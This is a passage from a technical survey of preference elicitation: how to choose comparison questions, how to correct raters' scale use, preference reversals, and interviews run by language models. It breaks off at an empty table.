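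The set of candidate outcomes matters as well as the rule for choosing among them. When Lin and colleagues used EUBO to pick from every combination of attribute values within broad limits, it wasted questions on outcomes that no experiment could have produced, such as a model with 99 percent accuracy and a delay of 5 milliseconds. It did better when it picked from outcomes that the experiments so far made plausible. A system can also decide not to ask. The algorithm in Wu and Sun's *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) draws pairs of plausible utility functions at random and asks only if the functions in each pair differ enough, on average, in how they compare the two options.

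Choosing pairs carefully gained little in a test that Kobalczyk and colleagues report in an appendix. They compared selection rules using two questions per round and a simulated decision maker who never erred. After 16 rounds, the average best utility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.939 with EUBO and with BALD, and 0.919 with random pairs. EUBO had reached 0.917 by round 13, so it saved about three rounds. The standard errors were 0.006 for EUBO and 0.009 for random pairs, and the researchers call the differences "not substantial". They write in the text that the averages cover every benchmark problem, but in the table's caption that they cover three.

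Astudillo and colleagues found a clearer advantage for EUBO, which beat random selection and four other rules on five of six problems over 150 questions with noisy answers. Showing four options at a time instead of two led to good options in fewer questions. One problem was based on 100 real judgements of which animation looked more like fire, but even there the answers came from a program fitted to those judgements. The case for EUBO therefore comes from simulations. A real person may find its questions harder than random ones, because it tends to pair good options with each other.

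### When some choices matter more than others

Often the aim is to choose a *policy*, a rule that determines the outcome in many cases. Suppose the engineer's company runs two services. One training recipe would produce model B for the first service and model D for the second. Another would produce A for the first and C for the second. The engineer prefers B to A and C to D, so each recipe wins one comparison. But the recipe that produces A and C has the higher total utility, 171 against 157.

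Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method can always find the best policy from comparisons within single cases. A second engineer might have the same order of preference in each service, but with a gap of 15 points between B and A and 1 point between C and D. Both engineers give identical answers, so any method recommends the same recipe to both, and it is wrong for one of them. More answers of the same kind don't help. The paper is about language models, where the cases are users' prompts. In its example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100 units, and another improves the style of two other replies, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons.

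Their remedy is to measure the strength of each preference in money. Five people said how much they would pay to replace one reply with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. In one experiment, the two language models differed on only three prompts, so people could also say directly which model they preferred. Training on the amounts selected a model they liked at least as much as the alternative in 90 percent of 401 trials. Training only on which reply people preferred did so in 83 percent, although this method has no guarantee of selecting the better-liked model. In a full training run, using the amounts improved results on the pairs that people valued most and worsened them on questions of style.

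The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whatever they have already spent. Strength of preference can also be measured without money. In *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011), people answered on a continuous scale instead of picking a winner. The system learned faster from these answers than from plain choices, including under adverse conditions.

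Plain choices can measure strength too, if the options are gambles. In Ramsey's method, the engineer states the exact chance of B that makes a gamble between B and D as good as C, but they can instead choose between C and gambles with a 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75 percent chance of B. Those four choices place C between 87.5 and 93.75 percent of the way from D to B. A policy is also a gamble, because nobody knows which case will come up next. Asking the engineer which recipe they prefer would therefore settle the matter in one comparison. The theorem limits questions about one case at a time, not comparisons of whole policies. But comparing whole policies can be very demanding. Whitfill and Slocum think a person might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose language models.

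A system can also infer the strength of a preference from noise in the answers, as the Bradley–Terry model does. To measure the 15 points between C and D, it could compare a series of models between them, each 2 or 3 points from the next, and add up the gaps. Whitfill and Slocum object that people choose a text without a spelling mistake over the same text with one almost every time, just as they choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice. People are consistent about the spelling mistake only because it is so easy to see, so the example clearly contradicts the assumption that noise is constant. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that most datasets contain only one answer per pair, so a system can't observe how often people choose each option.

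They also report that the amounts people offered don't follow a logistic distribution, and they count this against Bradley–Terry. This argument is weaker, because the model describes the errors people make on a given pair and implies nothing about how the gaps vary from one pair to the next.

### Cycles

Both response models assume that the answers depend on a fixed utility function. Someone who follows a sensible-looking rule of thumb may not have one. Suppose the engineer picks the faster of two models if their delays differ by more than 50 milliseconds, and otherwise the more accurate one. Three models have accuracies of 88, 90 and 92 percent and delays of 50, 90 and 130 milliseconds. The engineer prefers the third to the second and the second to the first, because each pair's delays are close and the more accurate model wins, but prefers the first to the third, because it is 80 milliseconds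 faster. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce such cycles in the laboratory. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble showed the payoff as a number and the chance as a shaded part of a disc, so the payoffs were easier to compare. Tversky screened 18 students, picked the eight whose answers suggested a cycle, and had them compare every pair 20 times over five weeks. One of them chose the higher payoff in 75 to 85 percent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 percent of the time. By Tversky's test, five of the eight violated transitivity. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

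Researchers still disagree about what these data show. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking. People may instead have a transitive order at every moment but switch between orders, which can produce a cycle in their majority choices. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, report that a corrected version of Tversky's test found violations in only one of the eight students, and that later methods found them in three. In four replications, more than 20 percent of participants showed strong evidence of a cycle in their majority choices. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any rule of the kind Tversky proposed. Ranyard and colleagues find that some participants' choices are better explained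 by a model in which people weigh the differences on both attributes against each other. It seems safe to say that some people have real cycles when the options are likely to produce them, and that most people's cycles are hard to tell from noise.

A system that finds a cycle should therefore check which options are in it. With a noise level of 2 and independent errors, the engineer would produce a cycle among A, B and C by chance about 20 percent of the time, because the three are so close. A cycle that includes D, or one that keeps recurring in the same direction, would suggest that the cycle is real. If the system treats a real cycle as noise, it will overestimate the noise level and recommend an option that the person would reject in favour of another.

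### Ties, position and easy attributes

Tversky didn't let people call two gambles equally good, and the response models above don't allow for ties either. Someone who sees no difference has to pick at random, and the system records that pick as a preference. The usual sign of this is that people reverse their answers when a question is repeated. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers models with limits of discernibility, in which people can't tell very similar options apart. If the engineer reported a tie whenever the perceived gap was below 1 point, the answers about B and A would be 50 percent B, 24 percent A and 26 percent ties. A tie is useful because it shows directly that the gap is small.

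The position of an option can also matter. If being on the left were worth an extra point to the engineer, they would choose B over A 76 percent of the time with B on the left and 50 percent with B on the right. Asking the same question with the positions swapped reveals this bias. Tversky randomized the positions and the order of the pairs, and mixed in irrelevant gambles so that people would not remember their earlier choices. Randomizing keeps a bias from favouring any one option, but the bias still adds noise.

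The hardest failure to notice is when people choose by whichever attribute is easiest to compare. In Tversky's original experiment, 13 of 36 students chose between neighbouring gambles by payoff and between the two extreme ones by probability. Only 6 did so when he made the differences in probability larger, and 8 when he made the differences in payoff smaller. An engineer who sees accuracy as a number and delay as a coloured bar may well decide close cases on accuracy alone. The answers would be consistent, so to detect this the system would need to change the display and check whether the estimated exchange rate between accuracy and delay changed too. Selecting pairs with EUBO could make the problem worse, because as the search narrows, more of the questions concern similar options, the kind those students decided by payoff.

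## Asking for ratings, and why they disagree with comparisons

A score of 6 out of 7 is only useful if the decision maker would also give a 6 to another outcome that is just as good. So before collecting scores, a system has to fix the scale and anchor it by describing or illustrating what some of its points stand for. It might tell the engineer that 1 is a model nobody would deploy, 4 is the model now in use and 7 is the best model they can imagine.

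Practice rounds help too. In *DARC* (2026), a study of language-model replies, people scored a shared set of examples from 0 to 10 and received feedback on how they had applied the instructions before the real task. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5, with reference paintings for each level available in a side panel throughout.

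### Correcting for how people use the scale

The usual response model for ratings is a straight line with noise:

score = *a* + *b*·*u*(*y*) + error.

The offset *a* is higher for generous raters, and the spread *b* is higher for raters who use more of the scale. If a person's *a* and *b* stay constant, their scores are as good as any other cardinal scale, apart from noise and rounding to whole numbers.

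Suppose the engineer gives models A, B, C and D the scores 6, 6, 6 and 2, and a colleague gives them 4, 4, 4 and 2. The standard correction subtracts each person's average and divides by their standard deviation. Both people then score A, B and C at 0.58 and D at −1.73, so they appear to agree completely. But the engineer may mind D's delay more than the colleague does, in which case the correction has erased a real difference. The correction also fails if the two people rated different models. If one of them saw only good models, that person's corrected scores would still average zero, and the good models would look mediocre.

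Corrections are also unreliable when each person gives only a few scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, who chaired the programme of a large machine-learning conference in 2012 and found adjusting reviewers' scores "significantly harmful". They add that the relationship between two reviewers' scores may not be linear. One reviewer's 0.2 may mean the same as another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9.

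Anchors don't remove these differences. Even with the reference paintings at hand, the average score in Zhao and colleagues' study ranged from 2.30 for the strictest expert to 3.65 for the most generous. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10 percent of cases, and another did so in 81 percent.

Keeping only the order of each person's scores, as many researchers have concluded we should, throws away information. Wang and Shah prove that this is true even if all we know about how people use the scale is that they give better items higher scores. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer's order contains a single item, so a method that uses only orders has to guess which item is better and is right half the time.

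Suppose two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. The generous reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Always picking the item with the higher score is no better than guessing, because the generous reviewer's item always scores higher. But the gap between the scores is 0.8 when the generous reviewer has the better item and 0.4 when the strict reviewer does. Wang and Shah's method uses this difference by picking the higher-scored item with probability (1 + *w*)/2, where *w* grows with the gap *x*, for example *w* = *x*/(1 + *x*). With that choice of *w*, it is right 72 percent of the time when the gap is 0.8 and 36 percent when it is 0.4, or 54 percent on average. The method beats guessing whatever the reviewers' scoring habits, which no deterministic rule can do.

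The advantage can be arbitrarily small, so the result shows what is possible more than it gives a reason to prefer ratings. Wang and Shah also limit it to careful work such as peer review, because hurried workers may give scores that contradict their own rankings.

Even when a system has only one decision maker, that person's scores can drift. Showing the person the reference models again from time to time helps keep the scale consistent.

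### What a rating adds and what it loses

Rating takes only one judgement per option. Zhao and colleagues had three categories of 50 paintings, so each category needed 50 ratings but had 1,225 possible pairs. They used 612 of those pairs, and the 15 experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating. A more economical choice of pairs would have reduced the difference, but sorting 50 options takes at least 215 comparisons even when every answer is correct.

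Ratings also show how good each option is, as well as how it ranks against the others. If the engineer gives four models 2, 2, 1 and 1, another training run is probably worthwhile. With comparisons alone, we would have learned which model she preferred but not that it was poor. The anchors make this possible, since a score of 2 in effect compares the model with the one in use and the one nobody would deploy.

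Zhao and colleagues used ratings in this way to give their comparisons a scale. For each category and each quality they judged, such as composition or brush technique, they picked as anchors three to six paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on. They then used two statistical methods to turn the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. Without the anchors, the two methods ranked the paintings in nearly the same order, but their scores differed by 0.28 points on average. The anchors reduced the difference to 0.16.

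Ratings mainly lose fine distinctions, as with the engineer's three 6s. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), people rated two language-model replies to the same prompt from 1 to 5, then said which was better and by how much. Among pairs with the same helpfulness score, 45.5 percent still had a consistent winner.

### Two formats, two verdicts

Ties like these explain much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons in *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). The researchers collected both for the same answers, written by a small language model, Alpaca-7B. To rate answers, people scored each one separately from 1 to 7. To compare them, people saw two answers and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into verdicts, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s were a tie. Across 500 pairs, the verdicts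 from the two formats matched only 40.6 percent of the time.

Their figures can be regrouped by the type of match or mismatch:

| Verdict from ratings | Verdict from comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One answer wins | The same answer wins | 27.3% |
| Tie | Tie | 13.3% |
| Tie | One answer wins | 27.5% |
| One answer wins | Tie | 17.5% |
| One answer wins | The other answer wins | 14.2% |

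About three quarters of the mismatches are pairs that were tied in one format but not the other. Ties were common in the ratings because people scored about 80 percent of the answers above 4 and gave many of them a 7. Only 41.5 percent of pairs had a winner in both formats. The winner was the same in 66 percent of those, which is poor agreement given that chance alone would produce 50 percent. The rest were reversals, which make up 14.2 percent of all pairs.

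Some of this disagreement would have occurred even if the format had stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one person's comparison matched the majority verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1 percent of the time. The two formats therefore disagreed about as much as people using the same format did, so the 40.6 percent figure greatly overstates the effect of changing the format.

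The format does seem to have an effect of its own. The mismatched pairs were closer in quality than the matched ones, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people decide such cases by putting one quality, such as accuracy, ahead of another. In one of their examples, the people comparing preferred a dense answer to a dull one, while the people rating marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions. But according to the paper's abstract, raters tend to favour dense answers, so there may be no general rule about which qualities count for more in each format.

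The researchers then trained one scoring model on ratings and another on comparisons. They had too few human judgments, so they used ratings and comparisons from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each scoring model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new questions. People judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows each scoring model's gain in win rate, in percentage points, over picking answers at random.

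| How people judged the picks | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By rating | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Training on comparisons looked clearly better when people compared and no better when they rated. The model trained on ratings had a 0.7-point lead in the bottom row, but a share of wins based on 553 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so that lead could easily be chance. Anyone who tests a system in only one format may therefore credit the system with an advantage that comes from the format.

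Wang and colleagues found a much closer match between ratings and comparisons than Bansal and colleagues. In their data, the difference between two replies' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the stated preference. Strong preferences nearly always went with a difference of 3 or 4 points. The match is close partly because the data were cleaned. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar preferences and dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even those three were far apart.

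They also compared the formats as training data, using the same replies for both. The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that measures how often a scoring model prefers the better of two replies. Training on helpfulness ratings gave a score of 93.0. Training on comparisons gave 91.5 when the model learned only which reply won, and 92.7 when it minimized

−*m*·ln σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)),

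where *r* is the model's score for a reply and *m* is 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The choice between ratings and comparisons thus made less difference than the choice between two ways of using the comparisons. Starting from the model trained on ratings and continuing with the weighted comparisons gave 93.7.

Another likely reason for the high correlation is that the people in Wang and colleagues' study saw both replies together when they rated them, whereas Bansal and colleagues' raters scored each answer separately. Psychologists have found that judging options together rather than separately can by itself reverse a preference.

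### Seeing options together or one at a time

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students what salary they would offer two programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the language the job required. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both candidates offered more to the one with more experience ($33,200 versus $31,200). Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with higher grades offered more ($32,700 versus $26,800). Everyone answered the same question about salary, so the reversal must have come from whether students saw the candidates together or separately.

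Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate on their own. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent average but had little idea whether 10 programs was a lot. When they saw both candidates, they could tell that one had seven times as much experience as the other. People therefore give hard-to-evaluate attributes more weight when they see the options together.

If this is right, explaining the attribute should remove the reversal. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003 percent distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01 percent. Everyone learned that less distortion meant better sound. Half of the participants also learned that distortion in players on the market ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 percent. The table gives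 the average price people were willing to pay.

| Told the range? | How people saw the players | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Together | $228 | $204 |
| No | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | Separately | $222 | $177 |

Telling people the range was enough to make the separate judgements agree with the joint ones. This is a strong argument for anchoring the attributes as well as the rating scale. In another experiment, 294 students rated a university applicant from 0 to 10 after seeing the applicant's score on an unfamiliar test. When students had no further information, the average rating was 5.1 for a test score of 1,100 and 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

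An engineer who has never worked with delay figures is in a similar position. If the engineer rated each model alone, the delays of 120 milliseconds for A and 60 for B might make no difference, and the ratings would follow accuracy. With both models on the screen, the engineer would notice that A is twice as slow. The effect should weaken over a long rating session, because people remember earlier options. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, and in most of their experiments, people in the separate condition saw only one option.

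Newer evidence supports the basic finding. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set with 31 intact dishes and a few broken ones, but only when they saw the sets separately. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated Hsee's experiments with 403 people in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. The effect sizes in three experiments were 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 originally, according to the replicators' conference summary, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025). Support was weaker for the less surprising part of the claim, that people prefer the larger option when they see both.

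The way people respond can also cause reversals. In Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's 1971 experiments, people chose between gambles and also set a minimum selling price for each. Many people choose a likely small win, such as a 90 percent chance of $10, but put a higher price on an unlikely large one, such as a 10 percent chance of $90. According to the standard explanation, which Hsee summarizes, an attribute gets more weight when the answer is on the same kind of scale. Prices are in dollars, so the dollar prize counts for more when people set a price than when they choose. Similarly, a rating from 1 to 7 might give extra weight to an attribute that already looks like a score, such as accuracy in percent, but this is a conjecture.

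People usually see both gambles when choosing but often see only one when pricing, so these experiments can mix up the effects of how the gambles are presented and how people respond. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* describes experiments that separated the two. When people saw the gambles separately, they favoured the riskier ones both when choosing and when pricing. Replacing ratings with comparisons usually changes both the presentation and the response. A system can change only the presentation by showing several options together and asking people to score each one, as Wang and colleagues did.

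Joint judgements can mislead. In *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004), people who saw options side by side exaggerated how much the differences would matter to them later. Anvari and colleagues (2021) found the same effect for differences in quantity. People who compared selling 80 copies of a book with selling 160 predicted a larger difference in happiness than separate judgements showed. The engineer's users will experience only the model that is put into use. If they can't tell 60 milliseconds from 120, a comparison that makes the difference obvious will give it too much weight.

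### When scoring beats comparing

Anyone can turn a set of scores into an order, but scores are sure to contain at least as much information as comparisons only if people make the same kinds of errors in both formats, as *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on a crowdwork site with 100 workers per task. Each worker either gave numbers or picked the larger of two. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both formats.

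| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time comparing (s) | Time scoring (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 | 342 |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 | 185 |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 | 181 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 | 525 |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 | 305 |
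| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 | 134 |

Comparing produced fewer errors in every task, but the advantage was only 2 and 5 percentage points for the taglines and search results, the tasks most like preferences. Those two tasks have no correct answers, so an "error" is a disagreement between workers. The times are for the whole task, and the comparison version grouped the items in pairs and may have required fewer answers, so each answer wasn't necessarily quicker.

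Fewer errors per answer aren't enough to make comparisons the better choice, because each answer also carries less information. Shah and colleagues analysed the trade-off for *n* answers about *d* options whose utilities lie between −*B* and *B*. If each score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ_c, the average squared error of the best estimate is *d*σ_c²/*n*. If comparisons follow the probit model with noise σ_o in the perceived difference, the worst-case error of the best estimate lies between

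0.0008·*q*·*d*σ_o²/*n* and (5/*q*²)·*d*σ_o²/*n*,

where *q* = Φ(2*B*/σ_o)·(1 − Φ(2*B*/σ_o)), which is always below 1/4. Both formats improve at the same rate as answers accumulate, so once there are enough of them, the better format depends on the noise and not on the number of options or answers.

The bounds are too far apart to settle most real cases. Even at the most favourable *q*, they guarantee a win for comparing only when σ_c is about 9 times σ_o, and a win for scoring only when σ_o is about 70 times σ_c. For options that are close together relative to the noise, a standard large-sample calculation gives a much sharper boundary: comparing wins when σ_o is less than about 1.13·σ_c. A comparison includes the errors in judging both options, so an engineer who judged each model equally well in both formats would have σ_o = 1.41·σ_c, and scoring would win. Comparing wins only if the engineer's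 error on each model is at least 20 percent smaller than when scoring. The calculation ignores drift and the rounding of scores to whole numbers, both of which count against ratings.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the true quantities from five workers' answers at a time. For city distances, where scoring had been much noisier, comparing gave about half the squared error, 0.168 against 0.330. For spelling mistakes, scoring gave the lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but the difference was tiny given how much the results varied between groups of workers. Comparing gave the more accurate order in all three tasks they analysed. They recommend measuring the noise in each format with a small trial on questions with known answers. Questions about preferences have no known answers, so a system would have to estimate the noise by repeating questions.

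In a more recent test by Zhao and colleagues, five experts judged the same paintings in both formats. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's consensus at between 0.777 and 0.923 for comparisons, and between 0.714 and 0.870 for ratings. These ranges overlap a great deal, and the comparison rankings used many more judgements, about 24 for each painting instead of one. To make the test fairer, the researchers converted the ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4 percent of the pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7 percent when the verdicts were derived from their ratings. The experts always did the comparisons second, after a two-day break, so familiarity with the paintings may have helped.

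A small study of image captions shows how the choice of pairs can make comparisons look more reliable. In Minni, Zhang and colleagues' *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), two people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.65, while two people's comparisons agreed 95 percent of the time. But the study had only eight participants and ten comparisons of this kind, and the options in each pair were on average 2.6 points apart on a 5-point scale. When people compared captions for the same image, which were 1.2 points apart, agreement fell to 90 percent. Comparing was less than a second faster per question than rating, since people had to read two captions instead of one.

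Agreement between people is an imperfect guide for a system that serves one person. If an expert has unusual taste, a format that reveals it will lower agreement, even though it measures that expert's preferences more accurately.

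## Asking for preferences in words

People can compare or rate only the outcomes that the system shows them. In a written answer, they can also describe outcomes and attributes that the system never mentioned, but only if they know what they want and think to say it.

### What words can carry

An engineer choosing among models A, B, C and D might write any of these sentences:

| Kind of information | Example | What the system learns |
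|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Customers will use it in live phone calls, so I lean towards B." | Why speed matters, and that other causes of waiting would matter too |
| Hard limit | "D is out, because over 200 milliseconds is unusable." | Which other models to rule out |
| Trade-off rate | "B beats A, because 20 milliseconds is worth a point of accuracy." | How to rank models that don't exist yet |
| Reason | "I turned down D for its delay, not because of the team that trained it." | Which difference between the options decided the choice |
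| Condition | "For overnight jobs I would take D." | When the usual preferences don't apply |
| Missing attribute | "C is the only one our licence lets us sell." | That accuracy and delay are not enough to describe the options |

No number of comparisons would reveal the licence, because the system has no record of it.

Some statements of preference remain more useful than others when circumstances change. *How to Talk so AI Will Learn* (Sumers et al., 2022) distinguishes instructions, which tell a system what to do, from descriptions, which tell it what outcomes are worth. The paper shows that instructions work better when the system has little freedom to act, and descriptions when it has to act independently. The instruction "Deploy B" is all a program needs to choose among these four models. If a fifth model is added, the instruction doesn't help the program evaluate it, but the program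 can still use the exchange rate.

### The order of the questions

An interview can start with an open question about goals, such as "What will people use this model for, and what would make it a failure?" This question should come first because any attribute the interviewer mentions may influence the answer.

The next questions are about outcomes the engineer has already seen: "You chose B over A. What decided it?" They tie general statements to actual numbers, so an engineer who wrote "it should be fast but still accurate" has to explain why saving 60 milliseconds mattered more than 2 points of accuracy.

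The system asks about edge cases last, to test the rules the engineer has stated. After reading "over 200 is unusable", it could ask whether the engineer would prefer a 99-percent model with a 210-millisecond delay or a 75-percent model with a 20-millisecond delay. The engineer would pick the slower one despite the 10-point penalty for exceeding the limit, so the system would learn that "unusable" was an exaggeration. The question is an ordinary pairwise comparison, but the system would have had little reason to ask it without the engineer's statement.

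### Letting a language model ask the questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model conduct the interview, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). At each step, the model receives the task description and the conversation so far, and writes the question it predicts will be most informative. A language model then uses the whole conversation to estimate the probability that the person would say yes to each new case, without an explicit utility function.

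The study tested three versions of GATE, in which the model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up cases for people to judge. In the preregistered experiments, 388 people each spent up to five minutes on one task with one method. Some wrote a description of their preferences instead of being interviewed. In the article task, others labelled real articles, which the system picked at random or for variety. Everyone given the same task then judged the same test cases.

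| Task | People | Test cases | How open questions compared with the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which online articles would you read? | 183 | 16 | Better than descriptions and labelled articles |
| When is it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread? | 121 | 28 | No significant difference from descriptions |
| Which strings look like valid email addresses? | 84 | 54 | Better than descriptions |

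The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. If it predicted "yes" with probability 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers recorded the improvement in this score after every minute and used the area under the resulting curve, which favors methods that learn quickly. At the end of the five minutes, the GATE methods were generally still ahead, but not always by a significant margin, so part of their advantage came from learning faster.

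The email result is also less impressive than it looks, because predictions based on written descriptions were slightly worse than those made with no information, and only one of the three GATE methods, the one with made-up cases, did significantly better than no information. People generally found the interviews less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no.

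These experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the accuracy results are dated, but newer models don't automatically improve them. When the researchers had GPT-4o read the same conversations, open questions still came out ahead for articles but fell behind for email addresses. For example, one person had said that an address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign. GPT-4o wrongly predicted that this person would reject user@domain.edu, while the older model correctly predicted that they would accept it.

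### Interviews that miss the decision

More time and a stronger model don't help if the questions are about the wrong things. In Su, Liu and Hu's *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), 46 adults typed answers to a language model for about an hour. It asked each of them ten questions about areas of their psychology, followed by three to five questions based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

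| What the prediction was based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| Ten main questions and answers | 39.5% |
| Whole interview | 40.0% |
| Interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

None of the differences was reliable, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points. For 26 of the participants, the researchers also replaced the tailored follow-up questions with four fixed ones. Accuracy was 39.4 percent with the fixed questions and 40.2 percent with the tailored ones, so there was no sign that tailoring the questions helped.

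The transcripts did contain information about the participants. GPT-5 could name the personality type of 33 percent of people in two guesses without the follow-up questions, and 54 percent with them. But when a second language model checked the transcripts behind the wrong predictions, in 85 percent of cases it found nothing that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. No human checked these judgements, although another model largely agreed with them.

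Su and colleagues conclude that interviewers should ask about situations that resemble the decision. This seems right, but their experiment doesn't show that it works. The fixed follow-up questions already did this to some extent, by asking about things like a forced compromise, and they didn't improve the predictions. Even so, a single question about delay might reveal that the engineer considers 20 milliseconds worth a point of accuracy, while an hour of questions about career, fears and values probably wouldn't.

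### Adding words to choices and ratings

Text is most useful when a system has little other information about a person's preferences. Recommender systems often use collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the behaviour of people with similar histories. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared this approach with predictions based on text profiles. The text-based predictions were substantially better when histories were short and remained competitive as histories grew. A table of features that a language model extracted from the profiles kept most of their predictive value. Combining the text, the table and the histories consistently gave the best results.

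The advantage for new users makes sense because "I like slow films with little dialogue" applies to thousands of films, whereas a history of three films may overlap with hardly anyone else's. An earlier paper, *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023), had already compared preferences described in words with preferences for particular items. It found that language models were competitive recommenders when little was known about a user.

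Many text profiles, however, are generated from data rather than stated by the person. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most systems create them by extracting keywords from reviews or by giving a language model data about the user's history. A profile based only on behaviour may be easier to read and correct than a list of numbers, but it can't include a preference that the behaviour doesn't reflect. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a working system for music, podcasts and audiobooks that lets users add notes such as "more jazz" and stores them separately from the record of what they have played.

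People can also correct a profile while the system is building it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports experiments in which a language model first identified ten dimensions on which the options differed, such as emotional depth for films. People then made 20 choices. After each one, they could correct three statements that the system would infer from it, such as that they loved emotional depth. The table shows how much the corrections improved predictions of other choices, in percentage points, compared with using the same ten dimensions and the choices alone.

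| How people corrected the statements | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each one | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Pick one of five levels, from "skip" to "love" | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of the gains were statistically significant, but the loss was not. The corrections helped most after the first few choices and less as more choices came in. People also preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes in every condition, including the one where the corrections didn't improve the predictions. A person's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

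An interview adds very little when hundreds of ratings are already available. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), 30 people each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 and had an interview with a language model. A system trained only on the ratings was off by an average of 0.561 points on new photographs. Adding the interview and image features written by a language model reduced the error to 0.549. The gain was larger for the photographs people liked most, where the average error fell by 21 percent. Overall, there was little room for improvement, because when people rated the same photographs again at least two weeks later, their scores changed by more than either system's average error.

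### Whether people know their own reasons

Everything so far assumes that people can say what drives their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people mostly can't, and that their explanations are plausible stories made up afterwards. In one experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

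This was a hard test because the stockings had no real differences to report. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, also point out that the early research on choices like the engineer's assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, although many people take shortcuts. In their experiments, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. For each person, the researchers estimated the weights from the choices and calculated how well they matched the stated weights.

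| Choices | Average correlation | Without people who used a single attribute |
|---|---|---|
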